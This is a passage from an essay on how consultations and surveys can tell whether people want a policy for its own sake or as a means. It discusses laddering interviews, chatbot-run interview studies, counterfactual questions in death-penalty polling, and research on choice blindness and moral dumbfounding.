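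The organiser can test the first possibility by asking him again what the bypass will cost. If he still says 200 million, the experiment has not yet shown whether cost matters to him. If he says 50 million, he has probably accepted the figure, although he might only be repeating what she told him. Hopkins and colleagues made this check and found that respondents lowered their estimates of the immigrant population, so disbelief is unlikely to explain why their attitudes hardly changed.

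Telling the other two possibilities apart takes more facts. If the man drops his objection after learning that the road will run through a tunnel, he might have been worried about noise or about the meadow. If he drops it after learning that barriers will make the road silent, even though the meadow will still disappear, his opposition was instrumental. If he still objects despite the barriers, he may want the meadow for its own sake, but he may also believe that it prevents floods. Each fact that doesn't change his mind rules out one instrumental reason, but the organiser will never be sure that she has thought of them all. He may also have opposed the bypass for so long that he carries on out of habit, as Mill observed people do, without any reason. His continued opposition is therefore weak evidence of a terminal want, and it becomes stronger only as the organiser rules out the other explanations.

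An experiment that tells people a fact can show no overall effect even when everyone's position depends on that fact. In the visa example, suppose half of the voters want more immigration and half want less. Nobody knows what the scheme would do, and half of each group supports it. Researchers then announce that it would increase immigration. Support rises to 80% among those who want more immigration and falls to 20% among those who want less. Overall support is still 50%, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the information made no difference. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking people which outcome they want before telling them anything, and by reporting the two groups separately.

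The average change across a whole sample can also understate the effect of a correction when most people never held the false belief. If 30% of a sample held it, and correcting it reduced support among them by ten percentage points, support in the whole sample would fall by only three points, which a small experiment could easily miss. To find out whether positions rest on an error, researchers have to measure who holds the false belief before correcting it, though asking about it may draw attention to the subject.

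Even when correcting one belief has a clear effect, an official may want to know more than the experiment can show, because it leaves all the other beliefs as they were. Correcting only the belief about the shops would have shifted the position of the resident on the noisy street away from her informed preference. In principle, an organiser could correct every relevant belief at once, but she would first need to know which beliefs each person's position depends on. She could ask the man who opposes the bypass why he opposes it, or whether he would still do so if it cost nothing, much as pollsters have asked supporters of the death penalty whether they would want it if it did not deter murder.

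## Asking why until the reasons run out

If a man says he opposes a bypass because the road would be noisy, an organiser can ask why he minds noise, and keep asking why until he names something he wants for its own sake. Interviewers call this *laddering*, because each answer is meant to take them a step from means towards ends. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces the method to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 doctoral dissertation. Hinkle thought that people's abstract ideas are harder to change than their concrete ones, and he needed a way to find the abstract ones.

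### From a snack to self-esteem

Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, set out the steps for market researchers. The interviewer first finds a difference between products that matters to the respondent. She might name three wine coolers and ask how two are alike and unlike the third, or ask why he prefers his favourite brand to the next best. Most people can name only 10 to 12 differences. The interviewer chooses which to pursue, or has the respondent rate their importance and pursues those rated highest. For each one, he says which side he prefers, and she asks, "Why is that important to you?" She then asks the same question about each new answer.

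In a study of salty snacks, one woman distinguished flavoured chips by their strong taste. The strong taste meant she ate less, which kept her from getting fat. That gave her a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman sort these rungs into attributes of the product, consequences for the consumer, and personal values. A ladder normally ends at a value because that is what the interviewer is trying to reach.

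Most of the steps in this ladder are beliefs about what leads to what. The woman may be wrong that strongly flavoured chips make her eat less, and a researcher who has the ladder knows to check that belief. A rating of the chips would not have revealed it. Laddering therefore collects the information that the will matrix leaves out and that a graph of wants and beliefs would need.

People often have no answer ready when asked why. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen if the product lacked the feature, or describing a particular occasion. The questions become more personal higher up the ladder, and people may fall silent, argue about something else or repeat an earlier answer in new words. The interviewer can then ask how another person might feel, or come back to the subject later.

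After the interviews, analysts sort the answers into common categories, count how often each category leads to each of the others, and draw the main links as a tree. The tree describes the group rather than any one person. Suppose ten people say that a strong taste makes them eat less, and ten others say that eating less saves them money. The tree could show a route from strong taste to saving money that none of the twenty described.

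### Keeney's test

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, applied much the same question to business and public decisions in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. He wants people to work out what they care about before they compare options. In his MIT Sloan Management Review article *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, he points out that people who draft air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of pollutants. Asking the people affected what they value would also bring up health, visibility and jobs.

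Keeney's test is to ask of each objective, "Why is that important?" If the objective matters because it helps achieve another, it is a means. If it is one of the essential reasons for caring about the decision at all, Keeney calls it *fundamental*.

*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists three questions to ask alongside "why?", taken from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "How can this objective be achieved?" leads down from ends to means. "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole, and "What do you mean by that?" leads from the whole to its parts. These are useful because "why?" does not distinguish a means from a constituent. Both jury supporters described earlier would answer "why?" by saying they want a fair legal system. Only the man who thinks judgement by fellow citizens is part of fairness would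 naturally call juries an aspect of it.

The result is often a network, since one objective can serve several others. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, gives the example of an oil company planning a pipeline. Fewer accidents would help save lives and protect the environment. They would also keep the pipeline running, which reduces repair costs and brings in revenue. If the company scored its options on accidents as well as on lives, damage and money, it would count the same benefit twice. A consultation makes the same mistake if it asks people to rate "fewer accidents" and "fewer deaths" separately and then adds up the ratings.

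A fundamental objective in Keeney's sense need not be a terminal want. A chapter-by-chapter summary of his *Value-Focused Thinking* explains that an objective can be an end in one decision and a means in another. Revenue may be fundamental for the engineers choosing a route, but the company's shareholders presumably want it for something else.

### Three places to stop

In the following invented ladder, a resident tells an interviewer that the public library should open on Sundays. She asks him why that is important, then why his answer is important, and so on.

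| Rung | The resident's answer | What else would do, if she stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library should open on Sundays. | |
| 2 | Teenagers from crowded homes would have somewhere quiet to study. **(Stop A)** | A school that opens its classrooms on Sundays |
| 3 | They would do better in their exams. | |
| 4 | They would have the same chance of a good job as anyone else. **(Stop B)** | Free tuition, apprenticeships or fairer hiring |
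| 5 | They would be happier. **(Stop C)** | Anything that makes teenagers happier |

The substitutes the council may offer him depend on where she stops. If she stops at A, it could satisfy him with a classroom. At B, a classroom would be enough only if it helped teenagers get good jobs. At C, it could offer a skate park.

A librarian consulting people about opening hours might reasonably stop asking why when a resident says he wants a place to study, even if he wants to study so that he can get a job. She can provide the space but has no control over who gets hired, and Keeney's approach matches objectives to the choices the decision-maker has. But she could not then report that the resident wants study space for its own sake.

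B looks like the natural end if he says that everyone deserves the same chance and has nothing to add. But she can always ask again, and he may mention happiness only because a second "why?" seems to require an answer. He may also want equal chances both for their own sake and because they make people happier. Asking "why?" reveals only the part of his support that depends on something further. To find the rest, she would have to ask whether he would want equal chances even if they made nobody happier. The next section discusses questions of this kind.

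Ladders also branch. When she first asks him why, he might add that old people who live alone would have company on Sundays. If she follows only his remark about teenagers, an open classroom will look like a complete substitute for the library, though it would do nothing for the old people.

Some laddering methods, such as the "five whys" used at Toyota, avoid these judgements by fixing the number of questions. *Advanced*, the background notes to a laddering program, explains that the program stops after two levels because questions about goals can quickly reach core beliefs that people may not want to discuss. Unlike a human interviewer, the program can't notice when this happens. After two questions, the resident would have reached better exam results, which he wants only as a means, and after five he would be explaining why happiness matters.

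### Handing the question to a chatbot

In a laddering interview, a trained interviewer questions one respondent at a time. Konya and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language model could conduct the interviews, since it can talk to any number of people at once. Participants would respond to a statement in their own words instead of voting on it. If someone agreed with it, the chatbot would ask why, then ask why again about the reason they gave, until they reached something they wanted for its own sake. The proposal appears in a footnote and does not explain how the chatbot would know when a participant had reached that point.

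Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried a different design in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). In their *moral graph elicitation*, a chatbot asks what an AI system should consider when it answers a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. It then drafts a card describing what the participant thinks is worth paying attention to, and the participant can correct it. Klingefjord and colleagues want the cards to include only things people attend to as part of living well, not things they attend to merely to get some result. The instructions already include this distinction between ends and means, so the chatbot does not have to work towards it one question at a time.

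Participants also compare pairs of cards and judge whether a person who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. These judgements form the links in the graph, but they rank values, so they can't show which wants serve which others. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. That is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a card that records a means, especially if a chatbot has worded it attractively.

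*What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews on a much larger scale by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic had already tried an automated interviewer on 1,250 professionals. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to the interviewer, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did, in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude drafts the questions for such studies, conducts the interviews and looks for themes in the answers, while researchers set the goals and check the findings.

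The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether anyone might develop AI in ways that went against their values. It also improvised follow-up questions. One participant, who published their conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, wanted help with research, organising and planning, because small tasks kept them from the part of their projects where they added most. The interviewer asked what handing over those tasks would free them to do, and they said they wanted to be like the conductor of a symphony. It asked what mattered to them about that role, and they talked about caring how their work is made. The interviewer then mentioned that they were halfway through and moved on to the next topic. This ladder ended after two probes because there were other questions to cover, and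 the participant may well have had more to say.

Claude then assigned each person's wishes to one main category. The largest was professional excellence, at 18.8%, and 11.1% mainly wanted to free up time for family, friends, hobbies or rest. Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity and named other priorities once the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. One office worker in Colombia said being more efficient had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

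Laddering is supposed to produce this kind of movement, and it suggests that a survey that recorded only first answers would have overstated how much people care about work. But Anthropic says "many" people did this without saying how many. The percentages also depend on where each conversation stopped. Someone who wants to answer emails faster so they can get home earlier belongs under professional excellence if the interviewer moves on after the emails, and under free time if it asks one more question. We therefore can't infer from the category sizes how many people hold each of these things as an end.

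The participants were Claude users who chose to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that these users had already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that asking about hopes before worries may have made their answers more positive. Claude also both asked the questions and classified the answers. If it tends to interpret a wish for efficiency as really a wish for time with family, it could steer the conversation toward that answer and then classify the response the same way.

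### Knowing when to stop

In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) tested how well language models recognise the end of a ladder. In their system, one model interviews people about problems with software while another, the judge, scores each exchange in the background and can suggest a different approach if the interviewer repeats itself or strays from the subject.

The researchers scripted the answers of two imaginary users, one reluctant and one terse. Each user gave the final answer only after the interviewer asked questions that built on what the user had already said. When a question was vague, the user stalled or went back to an earlier complaint. Since the scripted answers never varied, any difference in the results had to come from the questions. Four models each interviewed both users about three software problems, using three styles of questioning, and repeated every combination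 three times, for a total of 216 interviews.

The interviewer thought it had reached the end in 99.1% of interviews, but drew out the scripted final answer in only 81.0%. Typically, when it failed, it had stopped at an answer partway up the ladder. When it asked the terse user a series of whys, for example, it tended to treat a brief causal answer as the root of the problem. A chatbot in a public consultation could do the same and record "they would do better in their exams" as a terminal want. The organiser would see a ladder that looked complete and have no reason to doubt it.

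Real participants may be harder to interview than the scripted ones, whose scripts always contained a final answer. Only one human took part in the study, in an earlier trial of the system. LadderTeam also looks for something different from a terminal want. In its main style of questioning, a "value" is a requirement that programmers can implement. One of the paper's examples starts with a complaint about a table of patient data and ends with meeting care targets for billing, but probably no one wants to meet billing targets for their own sake.

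### From reasons to decisions

An interview that reveals what someone cares about should help predict what they would choose. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this with 46 adults in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model asked each person ten open questions about their life and psychology, then three to five follow-ups on anything unclear, emotional or characteristic in their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values or obligations conflict, and another model tried to predict those answers from the interview.

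The model got 40.0% right with the full transcript and 39.2% right with no information about the person. Guessing everyone else's most common answer got 40.7%. The interviews may have helped slightly, but by no more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than a fixed set.

Su and colleagues then used a separate model to look for the cause of the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of these cases, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms that were relevant to the dilemmas but didn't settle them.

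The formula for support helps explain this. Two people may both care about honesty and about loyalty to their families. If one gives honesty twice the weight of loyalty and the other does the opposite, they will choose differently when the two conflict. A ladder can include both ends without showing how much weight each gets, so even a perfect list of someone's terminal wants would not settle their position on many policies.

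The interviews, though, asked people about their lives, whereas laddering starts from a position a person has already taken and asks for the reasons behind it, so it doesn't have to predict that position. Su and colleagues also mention earlier research in which models given two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers nearly as consistently as the people did when they retook the surveys, although those surveys mostly asked about attitudes and not about hard choices. The new result matters most to an organiser who hopes to ladder people on one policy and use their ends to predict their views on another.

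### Whether people know their reasons

Laddering assumes that people can report why they want things. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson disputed this assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices rather than observe them, drawing on general ideas about why anyone would choose such a thing, much as an onlooker would.

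Laddering can still work to some extent despite this result, because "why?" can be a question about causes or about purposes. The position of the stockings influenced people's choices, but nobody was aiming to buy the stockings on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than onlookers do. A resident may not realise that he supports Sunday opening because a friend mentioned it that morning, but still know that he wants teenagers to have somewhere to study. An organiser looking for ends needs to know that purpose.

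People also had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. But public policies differ, and people can have real reasons for preferring one.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 2012) is harder to answer because it concerned moral and political opinions. People in Sweden rated their agreement with statements on a paper survey. The researchers had rigged the survey so that, when participants turned back to the page, two statements had the opposite meaning but the ratings were unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism appeared to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

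Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. If an interviewer had laddered one of them at that point, she might have heard that monitoring prevents attacks, that preventing attacks saves lives, and that saving lives matters in itself. Each step would have made sense, and the participant might sincerely have agreed with all of them, but the reasons would have supported a position the participant had never taken.

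Defenders can reply that the participants ticked boxes quickly, without the deliberation needed to form a will. Someone who had spent a weekend discussing surveillance might notice at once that their answer had changed. About three in ten participants did notice both reversals. Defenders can also reply that the participant in this example may really want to save lives, which would make the top of the ladder accurate even though the bottom is not. Neither reply helps much with an ordinary online consultation, where many people answer a question they have hardly considered.

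People also leave things out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that people making important personal decisions often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later accept as important. Laddering can uncover only the ends behind the reasons people think of. Reynolds and Gutman reduce this risk by using at least two ways of finding starting points, and a consultation could do something similar by also asking people what they would dislike about the policy.

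Defenders can also treat each ladder as a hypothesis about which beliefs a person's support depends on, and test it by correcting any that are false and seeing whether the support changes. If the resident supports Sunday opening because he thinks it would improve teenagers' exam results, evidence that it makes no difference to their results should weaken his support.

### Answers that nobody would reject

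The resident's ladder ended in happiness, and that of the woman who liked flavoured chips ended in self-esteem. Anthropic concludes that most of the wishes it collected "collapse into an underlying desire" for AI to help people live better, and not simply work faster. This is informative only in showing that most of the wishes weren't mainly about speed, as some people's might have been. Hardly anyone would want AI to make their life worse, so we would already expect people to want it to help them live better.

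This weakens the hope that terminal wants will reveal agreement. Someone who opposes Sunday opening might say that librarians deserve a day off with their families, then that families need time together, and finally that people would be happier. Her final reason is the same as the resident's, but their agreement about happiness doesn't help the council decide when to open the library, and they may not even mean the same thing by the word.

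If happiness has ingredients, as Mill thought, a person who says that equal chances would make people happier may mean that having an equal chance is part of a good life. In that case, an interviewer who writes down "happiness" and discards the answer about equal chances has lost what the person actually wanted. She could ask, "What do you mean by that?" and return to the earlier answer.

Reynolds and Gutman keep the lower rungs, treating the whole chain as the result because the links show how a particular product serves a general value. Keeney avoids the problem differently, by choosing objectives that fit the decision, so a library would not adopt happiness as its objective for opening hours. Both are sensible ways to use a ladder, but a chatbot that follows the 2023 proposal has to keep asking until it reaches something wanted for its own sake. It is likely to collect many answers like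 "happiness" unless someone tells it which ones to question.

### Questions that suggest their own answers

The question "Why is that important to you?" assumes that the thing is important and that there is a reason. Other questions suggest more of the answer. For example, Anthropic's interviewer asked the participant who published their transcript what handing over small tasks would free them to do. This implies that they wanted to save time for something else, and most people will think of something when asked. The wording may therefore explain some of the shift from productivity to family life.

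Reynolds and Gutman tell interviewers to act as interested but neutral recorders and to avoid showing approval or surprise. The chatbot in the transcript did not follow this advice. It called the participant's comparison with a conductor "a powerful image" and later called another answer "beautifully articulated". When the participant said they always felt in control while using a particular tool, it replied that control seemed really important to them, and it returned to the subject several times. Control may well matter a great deal to the participant, since they raised it themselves and, on rereading the conversation three months later, were surprised by how little their views had changed. But we can't tell from the transcript alone how much they would have said about it without encouragement.

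Human interviewers can be worse. In one technique that Reynolds and Gutman describe for sensitive subjects, the interviewer reveals something personal about herself, usually invented, to make the respondent less inhibited. They call it the most dangerous option, and a public body could hardly defend lying to the people it consults.

Asking participants to confirm the finished ladder is a weak safeguard, because people can find a description of themselves persuasive even when it is wrong in predictable ways. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had an AI system infer the values of 20 people from a month of their chats and explain its conclusions to them. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the system's estimates agreed only moderately with the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire. It tended to overestimate how much they valued independence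 of thought and action and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, defend the method by arguing that results are clearer when researchers respect its basic assumptions. They compare "soft" laddering, done in conversation, with "hard" laddering, in which people usually fill in a form one step at a time, and say that both need further validation. Reynolds helped develop laddering, yet he still thought it needed more validation two decades after his article with Gutman.

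Chatbots make it much easier to test whether a question's wording affects the answers. An organiser can ask a random half of the participants what saving time would free them to do, and ask the rest whether they want to save time for some further reason or simply like getting things done quickly. If many more people in the first group mention their families, the wording is prompting some of those answers. If the two groups give similar answers, she has more reason to think that participants already wanted time with their families before she asked.

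## Asking whether people would still want it if it did not work

Laddering traces a want upwards through the reasons a person gives for it, whereas the *counterfactual test* asks whether the person would still want something if it had none of its expected effects. If they would, the want is at least partly terminal. In the formula for support, the test sets the believed effect on every further objective to zero. Anna's support for the reactor ban would then fall to zero, while Ben's would stay at 0.4.

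An organiser who asks only whether people would still want the ban if it did not prevent deaths has not carried out the whole test. Someone might say yes because they expect the ban to make electricity cheaper, so a yes shows only that preventing deaths is not their sole reason for wanting it.

Costs are effects too, so a question that removes only the benefits can miss a terminal want. Suppose a woman wants her town to restore its old theatre because she loves the building, and expects visitors to pay for the repairs. If an organiser asks her to suppose that no visitors would come, she may say no because her taxes would have to rise. She loves the theatre as much as before, but not enough to accept the higher taxes. To detect her terminal want, the organiser has to ask her to suppose that no visitors would come and that the repairs would cost nothing.

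Yes-or-no answers also hide how much support falls. Someone whose support drops from 0.6 to 0.1 still says yes, though most of their support was instrumental. And a want can pass the full test without being terminal if people hold it out of habit or because of what the thing stands for or belongs to.

### Marshall's informed citizens

Researchers have tried versions of this test on the death penalty since the 1970s, largely because of Justice Thurgood Marshall's concurring opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). In that case, the United States Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment as cruel and unusual. Marshall argued that the penalty was unconstitutional partly because the American people found it morally unacceptable. He thought polls could not settle whether they did, because Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. He relied instead on how people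 would judge it if they were "fully informed as to the purposes of the penalty and its liabilities".

Marshall considers six purposes the penalty might serve: retribution, deterrence, stopping the offender from killing again, encouraging guilty pleas, eugenics and saving money. He argues that the last five cannot justify it. For example, he says life imprisonment deters murder just as well and costs less than execution. If citizens accepted all this, they would have no instrumental reason on the list for wanting the penalty, only retribution.

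Marshall thought the facts would almost surely convince the average citizen that the death penalty was unwise, but he saw that a citizen who wanted retribution might still think it moral. He replied that nobody had ever seriously advanced retribution as a legitimate goal of American society, and that he could not believe Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". This is a factual claim about what people want for its own sake, and he offered little evidence for it. He pointed out that defenders of the penalty always argue from deterrence or something similar, but people may choose the argument they expect others to accept. Earlier in the opinion, he also conceded that many people demand vengeance after a particularly offensive crime.

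The word "purposeless" suggests that a want with no further purpose has no point. Charles Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, describes the same supporters more neutrally, as believing that some acts are bad enough to deserve death "regardless of whether it serves any other end". People who really believe this would pass the counterfactual test.

They might still turn against the penalty. For citizens who remained hesitant, Marshall adds that courts impose it in a discriminatory way and that states have executed innocent people. Someone who wants murderers to get what they deserve has good reason to be disturbed when a state executes an innocent person. If she changed sides after learning of such cases, it would be wrong to infer that retribution had never been an end for her.

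Cochran's *Marshall hypotheses* lists three claims that social scientists drew from Marshall's argument: that people who know more about capital punishment support it less, that giving people information about it turns them against it, and that information has no effect on those who support it for retributive reasons. The first is a correlation, so it has the same weakness as the simulations of an informed public. The third comes closest to the counterfactual test, because it predicts who will still support capital punishment without the expected benefits.

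In an early experiment, reported in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, Vidmar and Sarat (1976) gave residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, essays about the death penalty and then asked for their opinions again. Support fell among those who read about its effectiveness, but people with strongly retributive views changed their opinions less. In *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, Robert Bohm and colleagues (1991) used a semester-long college course instead of an essay. Retribution was the main basis of support, especially after the course.

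That last result has two possible explanations. Students who had relied on deterrence may have withdrawn their support, leaving those who had wanted retribution all along. Or some may have kept their position and found a new reason for it when the old one failed. Only the first would mean that the test had revealed an existing end. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to compare each student's reasons before and after the course.

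### What supporters told the pollsters

A pollster can ask people directly to suppose that a policy does not work, without trying to change their beliefs. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of northern California. Of these, 58.8% favoured the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Respondents were generally ignorant of the facts, and said their position would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong.

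Gallup asked national samples a similar question. In 1991 it asked supporters whether they would favour or oppose the death penalty if "new evidence showed" that it did not deter murder or lower the murder rate. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) reports the results, along with those of a 1986 poll and of a 1991 question about replacing the death penalty with life imprisonment without parole. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures and assumes that no opponents became supporters.

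| Supposition | Support before | Support after | Share of supporters who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrent effect (1986) | 70% | 51% | 73% |
| No deterrent effect (1991) | 76% | 52% | 68% |
| Life without parole available instead (1991) | 76% | 53% | 70% |

Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major reason the public supports the death penalty, while Ellsworth and Ross conclude that attitudes toward it do not stem from a set of reasoned beliefs. The Gallup figures partly support both conclusions. Roughly three in ten supporters said they would abandon the penalty if it did not deter, which is a lot of people for an official to misread. But the other seven in ten said they would keep it, so if we take their answers at face value, deterrence could not have been their only reason.

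Radelet and Akers also cite the Californian survey, in which about 82% of supporters but only 3.1% of opponents agreed that the country needs capital punishment to show criminals that it means business about wiping out crime. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ellsworth and Ross found that people tended to endorse every reason on their own side. A supporter may therefore agree with the statement without her support depending on it. The same habit makes it hard to identify "retributive" supporters by asking people whether they believe in retribution, because many who say yes would also say yes to deterrence.

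Some supporters of the death penalty already believed that it did not deter murder, without being asked to suppose so. In 1991, 76% of Americans favoured it, and 41% believed that it did not lower the murder rate. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% must have held both views. Their answers provide evidence that the hypothetical question cannot, because they were reporting what they believed and wanted at the time. They too could have had other instrumental reasons, such as keeping murderers off the streets.

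The question about life without parole removes much of that reason, since many people wrongly believe that a murderer who is not executed will be free after a short sentence. But we cannot tell from Gallup's figures how many people would keep their support under both suppositions. Support fell by 24 points under one and 23 under the other. If the same people withdrew their support each time, up to 52% of the public would have kept it under each supposition taken separately. If entirely different people withdrew it, only 29% would have done so.

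Even 29% could be too high for the two suppositions combined. A man's support might consist of 0.3 from deterrence, plus 0.3 from preventing escapes and early releases, minus 0.1 for the cost of trials. If only one benefit is removed, his support is still 0.2, so he says yes to each question. If both are removed, it falls to −0.1 and he would say no, because he wanted the penalty only as a means.

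The question about parole removes a benefit, but it also offers an alternative punishment. A retributive supporter might decide that spending the rest of one's life in prison is punishment enough. He would then switch sides because the alternative gave him what he wanted, and the pollster would be wrong to count his want as instrumental.

Ellsworth and Ross also suggest that support for the death penalty may be an emotional reflection of a person's ideological self-image. Such a person would keep her position whatever she learned about the penalty's effects, but might not care much about executions themselves. Her support would be more like the wedding ring than the miser's money, because it would stand for the sort of person she thinks she is.

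These proportions may not hold today. Support reached 80% in 1994 and has generally declined since. Gallup's October 2025 poll found that a "bare majority" still favoured the penalty, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*. If people who relied on deterrence were the most likely to stop supporting the penalty, a larger share of the remaining supporters would still want it even if it did not deter, but we cannot tell from the overall figures whether that happened.

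### A supposition people did not accept

All these answers depend on whether people really suppose what the pollster asks them to. Psychologists have argued over whether people do this when they read a story designed to contain no harm. Julie and Mark, who are brother and sister, have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, and the secret makes them feel closer. Participants are then asked whether it was OK for them to have sex.

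Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy presented this story to participants in an unpublished study in 2000. An interviewer challenged those who disapproved by pointing out that nobody had come to harm. The share who thought it was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, so 68% still did not approve. Many gave up one reason after another and ended up saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgement without supporting reasons. On their account, a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and the reasons come later.

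If that is correct, the objection has passed a demanding counterfactual test. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had never accepted the story's assurances. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable these were from 0 to 100, without asking whether the siblings had done wrong. The claim that the pair would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged only 25, and the claim that nothing bad would happen to them or those close to them averaged 20.

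In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard a counterargument ending with the statement that no harm "has occurred or will occur", and none changed their minds. The average number of reasons students chose from a list fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. By the usual criteria, the students were dumbfounded.

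Then the interviewer asked what they actually believed. All 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe the relationship would be unharmed. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 admitted that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. The counterargument had changed which reasons they were willing to mention but had hardly changed their beliefs.

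It also led some students to drop objections that had nothing to do with harm. Ten students had said that incest breaks a moral rule or is wrong in itself, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason. They seem to have inferred from the interviewer's emphasis on harm that no other kind of reason would count. An organiser who presses participants this way could therefore persuade someone to say that she has no reason for a perfectly good terminal want.

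Other students objected that the act *could* have caused harm. Royzman and colleagues compare this to condemning a drunk driver who happens to get home safely. A consultation also has to distinguish between harm that did not happen and harm that could not have happened. If people are asked to suppose that the reactor never had an accident, they may still object to the risk that was taken. Asking them to suppose that everyone knew in advance that it could not have an accident removes that risk too.

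The samples in these studies were small and consisted of students, and giving people a list of reasons may have encouraged some to choose reasons they would not have thought of. Participants might also have claimed to expect harm in order to justify their disapproval. This is less of a concern in the first study, where participants doubted the story without having to defend a moral judgement. In a third study, Royzman and colleagues questioned 53 students several weeks apart about their judgement and their beliefs. After accounting for what the students believed about harm and what they thought could make an act wrong, they estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

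That does not settle whether the effect exists. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe experiments in which an additional mental burden made people more dumbfounded without changing their judgements or making them easier to persuade. This fits Haidt's view that the judgement does not depend on the reasoning, but it also fits the view that people have reasons and find them harder to put into words when distracted.

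Some of the seven in ten death penalty supporters who told Gallup they would still favor it without deterrence may not have accepted the question's premise. Marshall quotes James Stephen, a Victorian lawyer who thought the deterrent effect of execution was more obvious than any proof could make it. A respondent who agrees with Stephen might hear "suppose new evidence showed" and think the evidence must be wrong. He would then answer "yes" because he still believes the penalty saves lives, but the pollster would record him as supporting it even without deterrence.

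### When people say "no matter what"

Some surveys ask people whether they would keep their position whatever the facts were. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, found that 64% of American respondents opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71% counted as absolute because they agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks.

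Most opponents thus seem to object to the technology for its own sake. But someone who believes that companies always understate risks may agree because he does not accept that the risks could be minor, just as Royzman's students did not accept that the siblings would be fine. Others may take the phrase as a forceful way of saying "strongly". Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and Robert Leeman used clearer wording to question the finding in *What Lies Beneath?* (2017).

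The question also sets a higher standard than the counterfactual test, because it removes the risks and then offers unlimited benefits. Suppose a woman thinks it is wrong to alter a plant's genes and gives this a weight of 0.4, but would accept it to end a famine. She has a terminal want, but she would correctly say it is not absolute. So the question can miss terminal wants of ordinary strength, while counting as terminal the wants of some people whose opposition depends on a risk they refuse to disregard.

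Psychologists call a value *protected* if the person holding it says they would not trade it for any amount of something else. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) asked people who said this to think of cases in which the benefits might be great enough to justify giving way. Many of the values then turned out not to be absolute. Someone who says that no forest should ever be cut down may make an exception once she thinks of clearing one to build a hospital.

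She has discovered that something else can outweigh her attachment to forests, but that does not make the attachment instrumental. Baron and Leshner's result shows how much weight people give to a value, and an organiser still has to find out whether they want the thing for its own sake.

Probing may also influence the answer. Bartels (2008), the psychologist rather than the political scientist who studied informed voters, found that people rely less on moral rules when the context draws their attention to costs and benefits, and react more in line with a rule when the context emphasises that it is being broken. An organiser who describes a famine in detail and then asks about altering genes may hear fewer appeals to rules than one who describes the alteration first. Neither order is neutral, so an organiser could use each with a random half of the participants and report any difference.

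### One changed fact brings others with it

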